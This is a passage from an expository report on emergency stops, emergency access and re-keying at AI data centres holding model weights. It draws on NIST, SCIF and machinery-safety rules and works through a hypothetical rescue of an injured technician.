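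The outage is only indirect evidence about emergency stops, because the engineers were trying to restart a service and nobody needed rescuing. Janardhan did not say how much of the six hours the access procedures took. He thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. That judgement is reasonable for restoring a social network, but not for reaching an injured person inside a hall.

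The failure could easily recur at an AI company. If the halt command, the engineers' logins and the badge readers all depend on one network, a single fault disables the remote stop and delays the person who drives to the site to cut the power. IDEC quotes a requirement that a machine with an emergency stop on a wireless or detachable control must have at least one other stop permanently available on the machine. An AI company could likewise wire its power switches directly to the breakers and store a copy of the access list on each badge reader. It could test this setup by disconnecting a site from the network and timing how long someone takes to shut it down.

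The outage also shows the danger of a command that reaches every site. One person accidentally stopped services around the world. A second approver might have noticed the mistake, or might have trusted the same faulty tool.

### Should stopping be easier than restarting?

One proposal is that stopping a model should always need less authorisation than restarting, changing or copying it. The main argument is that most mistaken stops are reversible. If a guard cuts power to the wrong row of servers, the company loses some hours of work, but if he approves a copy of the weights for someone posing as an engineer, the company may never get that copy back.

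Restarting needs more care because the reason for the stop may still be there. The technician's colleague might be kneeling beside the cabinet when an engineer in another building sees that the hall has lost power and turns it back on. ISO requires the stop to stay in effect until a person deliberately resets it, and the reset must not start the machine. The EU's Machinery Regulation has the same rule and gives the stop control priority over the start controls. According to IDEC, the standard also requires the machine's instructions to call for an inspection before anyone releases the button.

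IDEC also suggests a way to protect several people at once. After someone presses the stop button, each worker who enters the danger area puts a personal padlock on the button and keeps the key. One person can stop the machine, but it cannot restart until everyone has come out and removed their own lock. An AI company could use the same method on the breakers for the technician's hall, with a padlock for each rescuer.

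Restarting too quickly can cause damage even when nobody is in the way. When Facebook's data centres went offline, their power consumption fell by tens of megawatts. Engineers brought services back gradually because, Janardhan wrote, suddenly reversing the drop could have put electrical systems at risk.

In an emergency, it is usually better to halt the service and let two people approve a correction to the model, even when a small change seems likely to fix the fault without an interruption. An engineer working alone under pressure could introduce a new fault, and people who see the service running may assume that it is safe. Copying the model can stay under its normal controls, since no rescue depends on it.

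Some people would abuse a stop that needs no authorisation. A dismissed employee, an extortionist or a protester could halt a model to cause losses, and could do it again after every restart. Physical stops limit this, since the person has to be in the building and can affect only the equipment there. A command that works from any laptop could let someone with one stolen password halt every site. The company should therefore keep requiring a login for remote commands, but not for the button beside the machine.

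A thief could also use a stop to help hide a theft if the halted model monitors security cameras or checks the network for unusual activity. ISO's rule that an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions suggests that the company can run its alarms and cameras on separate equipment, and send guards to the site whenever a model that monitors security stops.

### Services on which lives depend

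The proposal is weakest where people's lives depend on the model. Suppose a model directs ambulances for several cities and handles 600 emergency calls an hour. If it stops, human dispatchers take over, but each call takes two minutes longer. If that delay is fatal in one call in 600, an unnecessary halt would kill about one person an hour.

Suppose the model has developed a fault and sends one ambulance in 100 to the wrong address. That is six an hour, and if a third of those patients die, leaving it running kills two people an hour. The halt would then save about one life an hour on balance. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why someone who sees a single ambulance go to the wrong address should not be able to stop the whole model alone. She cannot tell a single error from a fault that affects one call in 100. Someone on duty with the records of the last thousand calls could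 probably find out within minutes.

She still needs a way to act immediately on what she can see. She could send the ambulance to the right address herself, or disconnect her city from the model and leave the others connected. A worker pinned by a robot arm needs even less, since pressing the button on the arm protects the worker without affecting the model. A company that provides these smaller stops has much less reason to let anyone shut down the whole system.

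For the largest stop, two on-duty people could decide together, but NIST cautions against waiting for two approvals when people need an immediate response. The first person could therefore go ahead alone if the second did not answer within two minutes. The table applies this proposal to each kind of stop, with more authorisation required for stops that affect more people elsewhere.

| Stop | Who could stop it | Who could restart it |
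|---|---|---|
| **One machine** | Anyone nearby, with no login | Its operator, after an inspection |
| **Power to a room** | Anyone in the hall, the guards and the fire crew, with no login | The shift manager and an electrician, once everyone is out of danger |
| **One AI service** | Any on-duty engineer, or the customer's own overseer | Two authorised people, after they have found the fault |
| **A model at several sites** | Two on-duty staff, or one if the other does not answer in time | Two senior staff, one site at a time |

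Even a correct halt can kill people if nobody is ready to take over. Industrial plants protect their essential functions from security measures that could block them, and an AI company should identify its customers' essential functions before it offers a stop control. In the ambulance example, the cities would need enough trained dispatchers on every shift, and the dispatchers would need to practise without the model often enough to keep their skills. The company could also keep an older version of the model ready at another site, if that version did not have the same fault. If neither backup exists, the cities depend on the model too much for it to be stopped safely, and tighter authorisation for the stop button will not solve that.

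## How should emergency access be limited, logged and re-keyed?

Emergency access should open one door or one account for one purpose, be logged automatically, and end once the last rescuer is out. Most steps that protect the model weights afterwards, including collecting signatures, searching for missing drives and most re-keying, can wait until nobody is in danger. Re-keying means replacing the locks, codes, credentials or cryptographic keys that an emergency may have exposed.

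An AI company has to assemble this sequence from several sets of rules. NIST's catalogue covers overrides and accounts, the SCIF rules cover visitors, alarms and locks, and US secrecy rules cover what officials may tell rescuers. The table is a proposal based on these rules. A task belongs in the last column if it can wait an hour without putting anyone at risk.

| Step | During the rescue | Can wait |
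|---|---|---|
| **Declaration** | Someone reports that a person is hurt, and where | Proof, a written reason, a manager's signature |
| **Opening** | The door opens and the log starts automatically | Rescuers' names and identification |
| **Escort or observation** | A guard watches the door, if one is free | A personal escort for each rescuer |
| **Closure** | The doors stay open until the last rescuer is out | Locking up, ending emergency logins |
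| **Headcount** | The fire crew learns who is missing | Matching names to the visitor log |
| **Inspection** | Rescuers check for live metal, fire and gas | The search for missing drives and hidden devices |
| **Re-keying** | Servers erase their keys automatically | New codes, passwords and keys |
| **Review** | Nothing | Interviews, findings, changes to the plan |
| **Return to normal** | Nothing | Restarting the model, restoring the two-badge rule |

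### Declaring the emergency and opening the door

NIST suggests that a threat to human life or to an organisation's critical missions or business functions could justify an audited override of access controls. A company should probably exclude business emergencies from its rule for overriding door controls. If a stalled training run also justified an override, staff would use overrides far more often, and reviewers would struggle to pick out misuse, as happened with the Norwegian hospital records.

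The system has to record each override, but the guard shouldn't have to type anything first. A release button can automatically log the time and the door, and the guard can add the reason once help is on its way. If logging fails, the door should still open.

Under AC-14, another control in NIST's catalogue, an organisation lists the actions people may take without identifying themselves and records its reasons in the security plan. An AI company could list the emergency release, along with the power switches and machine stops that need no login. The SL5 draft bans cameras inside the hall, but one over the guard desk could show who pressed the release.

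### Accounts that expire and accounts that stay

Suppose an outside electrician needs to see the hall's power readings during the fire, and the shift manager creates an account for her. STIGViewer's *Automated Temporary and Emergency Account Management* reproduces the relevant NIST control, AC-2(2), under which the system automatically removes or disables temporary and emergency accounts after a period the organisation has set. This is useful because an administrator may well forget to close the account after a fire.

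A one-hour limit on the account would be too short for a fire like the one in Daejeon, which lasted 22 hours. The electrician would lose the readings while people still depended on them. The shift manager should be able to extend the account with one action, or the countdown could start only when the emergency ends.

Disabling an account may not stop what its user is already doing. NIST notes that when an organisation removes someone from a group, the system may not apply the change until that person next tries to open a file. The electrician might keep access to a screen she already had open. To end emergency access, the company has to close open sessions as well as disable accounts.

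NIST treats "accounts of last resort" differently. These accounts, which include local logins for use when the network is down, stay available and have no automatic end date, according to NIST's discussion (also reproduced by STIGViewer). The account in the colleague's sealed envelope is closer to this kind. If it expired after one use, nobody could use it in the next emergency, so the company should keep the account and change its password. NIST similarly explains that changing a shared password when someone leaves the group keeps former members from getting in.

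### Emergency accounts in the cloud

A company that rents computing from a cloud provider may need an emergency account that controls everything it rents. Staff would use this account if the normal login service failed or they could not reach any administrator. The account would seldom help an injured person directly, but somebody might need it to halt a model. The arrangement below applies NIST and SCIF rules to the cloud and does not come from a provider's own instructions.

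The company could keep two such accounts, each with its own password and physical security key, and store these credentials in safes at different sites. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) calls for storing the combinations to a SCIF's entrance doors in a different SCIF, since people outside couldn't reach a combination locked inside. Similarly, staff couldn't retrieve a cloud credential if its only copy were in a burning building.

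NIST's controls let an organisation restrict when an account may be used, monitor it for unusual activity and report that activity to named people. Any login to an emergency account is unusual, so each one should alert at least two people, none of whom holds the credentials. Otherwise, the person misusing the account might be the only one alerted.

Staff could test the emergency accounts every three months and after any change in who holds them. The test should include disconnecting the normal login service, because an account that gets its confirmation code through that service would fail if the service went down. After a real use, the company should replace the password and the security key and check whether the user created other accounts, because a new password would not lock out an intruder who had already set up another administrator account.

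### Watching the rescuers

SCIF staff may hold a perimeter door open only while a cleared person continuously watches it. This rule is useful in a fire, when a hose may keep both doors of the technician's hall open for an hour. The watcher can also count people in and out.

The ordinary visitor log records each visitor's full name, organisation, citizenship, purpose, contact person and time of visit, and visitors have to show government identification. If that took 30 seconds each, admitting eight firefighters would take four minutes, which is as long as the technician has if her heart has stopped. The SCIF rules on visitors do not include a shorter log for emergency crews. An AI company could have the guard write down the time, the fire engine and the number of people, then ask the fire service for names the next day.

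Emergency workers who see classified information in a SCIF must sign an inadvertent-disclosure statement "when feasible". They acknowledge in it that they saw protected information and agree not to reveal it. Signing doesn't undo the exposure, but workers learn that what they saw was secret, and investigators get a list of people to contact.

An AI company could ask for something similar, but a firefighter might reasonably refuse to sign a private company's legal form at the scene. The company should agree on the wording with the fire service beforehand and ask only those who saw something worth protecting, such as a research plan on a screen. Seeing a cabinet that holds model weights wouldn't count, because nobody can read the weights by looking at it.

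### Telling rescuers a secret

Rescuers sometimes need secret information. If classified equipment in a government laboratory contains a toxic metal, a paramedic treating a burned worker may need to know which metal it is.

A person can normally receive classified information only after an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. Section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526, published by the US Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), lets an agency head or designee authorise disclosure to someone otherwise ineligible when this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland.

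32 CFR 2001.52, part of eCFR's *Safeguarding*, sets the detailed conditions. The agency must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible. It must tell the recipients which information is classified, how to protect it, and that they must not reveal it, and it must obtain a signed nondisclosure agreement. If time is short, officials may use a less secure channel than usual. A federal body must keep physical custody of the information in all but the most extraordinary circumstances.

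Afterwards, the authority that made the disclosure must notify the agency the information came from. It has 72 hours, or until the earliest opportunity that the emergency permits, but never more than 30 days. The notice must cover:

- what the authority disclosed, and to whom
- how it passed on the information
- why the emergency required it
- how the recipients are protecting the information
- what briefings they received, with copies of the signed agreements

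The information stays classified even after the paramedic has used it.

These rules were current in August 2026. The regulation's text was up to date as of 12 August. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), which concerns guidance signed on 17 August, describes Executive Order 13526 as the source of the classification rules.

The regulation does not specify whether the paramedic has to sign before hearing the secret. On a strict reading, the signature is a condition of disclosure, so he would have to sign while his patient waited. The SCIF wording, "when feasible", is better for an emergency. Finding someone who can authorise the disclosure could also cause delay. The US Department of Homeland Security has dealt with this by delegating the authority to certain employees in advance, under a regulation published by FindLaw.

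The exception applies to US government classified information, so it would not normally cover a private company's weights. A company can still apply the principle of telling rescuers only what they need to know. The crew in the technician's hall needs to know the cabinet's voltage, where the batteries are and whether gas has entered the room, none of which reveals anything about the model.

### Closing the hall

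The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) treats every SCIF alarm as an unauthorised entry until someone has resolved it. A cleared person must arrive within 60 minutes, or another time the accrediting official has approved. That person inspects the room, tries to find the cause and resets the alarm before the guards leave. The alarm must not reset itself. The 2021 edition left these alarm rules unchanged.

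This presumption is useful after a rescue but dangerous during one, because guards who treated the technician's alarm as a break-in might hold her colleague at the door. An AI company should therefore apply it to the hall and not to the people trying to help. The company should assume a stranger has entered the hall until staff have inspected it, and the fire commander decides when it is safe for them to go in.

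A fire may also destroy the alarm. Cleared people must then occupy the SCIF until the alarm works again, or guards must continuously watch it from outside. After a fire, an AI company should post guards outside, because smoke and battery gases can linger.

If the guard counted six firefighters in and only five out, staff should treat the sixth as a casualty first and as a possible intruder second. A search for a casualty would also find an intruder, but locking the doors to catch an intruder could trap an injured firefighter.

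Once everyone is safe, the inspection can sensibly start with portable drives. Thiergart and colleagues require large transfers out of a weight enclave to travel on encrypted physical media, so an SL5 hall may well contain drives that staff prepared for transport. Staff can check these against an inventory in minutes, while opening every cabinet to look for hidden devices could take days. A missing drive would be urgent.

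The company should write down the recovery steps before an emergency. STIGViewer's *Classified Emergency Destruction Plans* (2026), from a checklist for US defence sites, requires plans for protecting, removing or destroying classified material in a fire, and for recovering it afterwards if necessary. Inspectors check that staff can easily find the instructions, for example beside a safe or at the exit from a secure room.

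### What re-keying means for an AI company

The SCIF rules require a new lock when someone loses a key or staff believe it has been compromised. Under the 2021 edition, staff "should" change combinations after a known or suspected compromise. The federal rule in the eCFR is firmer, requiring a change after any "possible unauthorized disclosure". Neither requires proof that anyone misused the combination, which makes sense because changing it takes little effort and proof may never turn up.

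These rules concern locks. Applying them to an AI company's other credentials and keys is an inference, and some of those are much harder to replace.

A company can cancel a badge or change a door code within minutes, and should do so if a guard lent his badge to a firefighter or read a code aloud in front of strangers. A code that nobody revealed can stay the same.

The company should replace any administrator password that someone typed in view of visitors, and any administrator credential stored on a computer that staff left logged in when they fled. It should also check how each administrator account was used while the hall was open.

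Because a weight enclave runs only signed software, anyone with the code-signing key could make a malicious program look approved. To replace the key, engineers create a new one, set the servers to trust it, sign the approved software again, and only then make the servers reject the old key. Rejecting the old key first would block all software signed with it, possibly including the software that halts the model. A company that keeps its signing key in another building would rarely need to replace it after a fire in the hall.

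Companies often encrypt a large file, such as a model's weights, with one key and then encrypt that key with another. Replacing the outer key takes seconds, but it does not help if someone has already seen the inner key. The company then has to re-encrypt the weights with a new inner key. For a hypothetical two-terabyte model, at one gigabyte a second, this would take about 33 minutes per copy. The company also has to re-encrypt any backups, because the old key still opens them.

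The best time for this work is before the model restarts. A NIST control allows access to security-relevant information, including cryptographic key management information, only while a system is in a secure, non-operating state. After a rescue, the hall is already in that state, and nobody inside is waiting for help.

### Weights that someone has already copied

Re-keying protects the company's own copies of the weights from then on, but it cannot recover a stolen copy. A thief who copied readable weights from a server's memory does not need a key, and a thief who took an encrypted file together with the old key can still open it. Re-keying works fully only against a thief who has a password or key but has not used it yet. If the thief has an encrypted file without its key, the company's best protection is to keep the old key secret, or destroy it once every legitimate copy uses a new one.

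The review therefore has to establish whether anyone could have copied the weights. The draft's limit on a weight enclave's outgoing connection would help. Suppose the limit were one gigabyte an hour and the weights took up two terabytes. Sending them out over the network would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, so at most one gigabyte could have left that way if a door stood open for an hour. Investigators could then concentrate on drives and on equipment that someone might have attached to a server.

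Staff should inspect hardware before reusing it if strangers could have reached it unobserved, if a cabinet's seal is broken, or if heat, water or an electrical fault may have damaged it. A person has to open the cabinet and compare it with photographs taken before the emergency, because software checks are not enough. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to support attestation, which lets a chip prove which code it is running, but a chip that passes might still be connected to a cable that somebody has tampered with.

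If staff still cannot rule out tampering, they can replace the equipment or move it to work that doesn't involve valuable weights. Close observation during the rescue leaves less equipment to inspect or replace. If a guard could confirm that nobody tampered with 50 of the 60 cabinets in a hall, staff would need to open only the other ten for inspection.

### The technician's case from the first minute

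The following timeline is a hypothetical example. The company's guard desk has an emergency release, a power switch for each row of cabinets and a hold button for the fire-suppression gas. Each row has its own encryption key. "Adapted" means that a rule for another setting requires or suggests something similar.

| Time | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **01:12:00** | Cabinet 41 faults. The colleague hears the blast from outside and tells the guard that someone is down | Inferred: a spoken report is enough |
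| **01:12:30** | The guard presses the release. Both doors open, the log starts, and the servers receive an order to erase their keys and readable weights | Override and log adapted from NIST; erasure inferred |
| **01:12:50** | The guard cuts power to row 5, which contains cabinets 41 to 50, holds back the gas and calls an ambulance and the fire service | Power switch adapted from NIST; the rest inferred |
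| **01:13:05** | The colleague goes in alone, tests cabinet 41 for live current and drags the technician into the corridor | Inferred |
| **01:14:00** | He starts CPR, two minutes after the shock | OSHA's four-minute guidance |
| **01:15** | The shift manager opens a sealed envelope and uses an emergency account to stop the ventilation from spreading smoke | Account adapted from NIST |
| **01:16** | A second guard reaches the inner door and starts watching the hall | Adapted from the SCIF rule on open doors |
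| **01:21** | Two paramedics and six firefighters arrive. The second guard reads them the stairwell code over an open radio and counts the firefighters in | Admission adapted from SCIF rules; the count inferred |
| **01:29** | The ambulance leaves with the technician, who is still wearing her badge | Inferred |
| **02:05** | Six firefighters come out, and their commander declares the hall safe | Inferred |
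| **02:10** | The guards shut the doors. The security shift leader reports to the chief security officer that row 5 never confirmed the erasure | Report adapted from the federal rule on possible compromise |
| **02:20** | The colleague and an on-call engineer inspect the hall together | Adapted from SCIF alarm rules and the SL5 draft |
| **03:05** | They reset the alarm | Adapted from SCIF alarm rules |
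| **03:40** | Staff finish changing the exposed code and password, and suspend the badge | Code adapted from SCIF rules; the rest inferred |
| **Next day** | The fire service supplies names, and engineers start on row 5 | Inferred |
| **Two weeks later** | The company completes its review | Inferred |

Row 5 never confirmed the order to erase because the guard cut the power 20 seconds after it was sent, before the ten cabinets could reply. Their memory would normally lose its contents soon after the power cut, but the company has no proof that it did. The guard was still right to cut the power at once, since waiting for confirmation would have left the technician against live metal.

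The log entry might read:

> At 01:12:30, guard 7 released both doors of Hall B from the desk after the holder of badge 0417 reported in person that someone was down at cabinet 41. Guard 7 cut power to row 5 at 01:12:50, and the holder of badge 0417 entered alone at 01:13:05. Guard 9 took over the inner door at 01:16. Nobody watched the cabinets before then. At 01:21, six firefighters entered, and guard 9 gave the stairwell code over an open radio. All six were out at 02:05, and the doors were shut at 02:10. Row 5 did not confirm erasure. At 03:05, the holders of badges 0417 and 0388 reset the alarm after inspecting the hall. Guard 7 completed this entry at 03:45.

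The release automatically recorded the first time and door, and the guards added the rest. The most useful part for an investigator is the admission that nobody watched the cabinets for three and a half minutes. If a company punishes guards for such gaps, they will probably leave them out of the log.

From this entry, the company can decide what to replace.

| Item | What was exposed | Decision | Basis |
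|---|---|---|---|
| **Stairwell code** | Anyone listening to the radio could have heard it | New code that night | Adapted from the rules on combinations |
| **Technician's badge** | It left the site with her | Suspend it until she returns | Inferred |
| **Ventilation account** | The shift manager read the sealed password | Keep the account, end the session, seal a new password | Keeping it adapted from NIST; the rest inferred |
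| **Keys for the other 50 cabinets** | Nothing known: the servers confirmed erasure by 01:13:00, before anyone entered | Keep the keys | Inferred |
| **Keys for row 5** | The servers never confirmed erasure, and nobody watched them for over three minutes | New keys; encrypt the weights and backups again | Inferred |
| **Code-signing key** | Nothing: it was in another building, and nobody used it | Keep the key | Inferred |
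| **Row 5 hardware** | People could have reached it unobserved, and the fault may have damaged it | Replace cabinet 41; open and inspect the other nine | Inferred |

If all 60 cabinets had shared one key, the doubt about row 5 would have forced the company to replace it everywhere.

### The final review

Someone who took no part in the response should lead the review. The reviewer has to consider the colleague as well as the strangers, because the colleague was alone in the hall with an unconscious witness for almost a minute. He had little chance to do anything in that time except test the cabinet and drag her to the door. Still, it would be better for a different cleared engineer to repeat his inspection, since he should not vouch for a room in which he was alone.

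The company also has to decide how long to keep the records. SCIFs keep visitor logs for two years after the last entry and alarm records for two years. They keep records of security incidents involving automated systems for five years or until investigators have resolved them. The wording is unclear about which applies if an investigation ends early, so the longer period is safer. Even five years may be too short if weights were stolen and the model is still dangerous by then, so an AI company could keep the whole file for as long as it protects the model.

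The hall can return to normal in stages. The 50 cabinets with confirmed erasure could restart after a general inspection, with the two-badge rule and the alarms back in force, while engineers finish with row 5 behind a guarded temporary barrier.

The review should examine delays to the rescue as closely as risks to the weights. Here it took 30 seconds to open the doors, and the reviewer might find that ten of those were spent lifting the wrong cover at the guard desk. The company could move the door release away from the power switches and put the stairwell key in a box that only the fire service can open, so that no guard has to read a code over the radio again.
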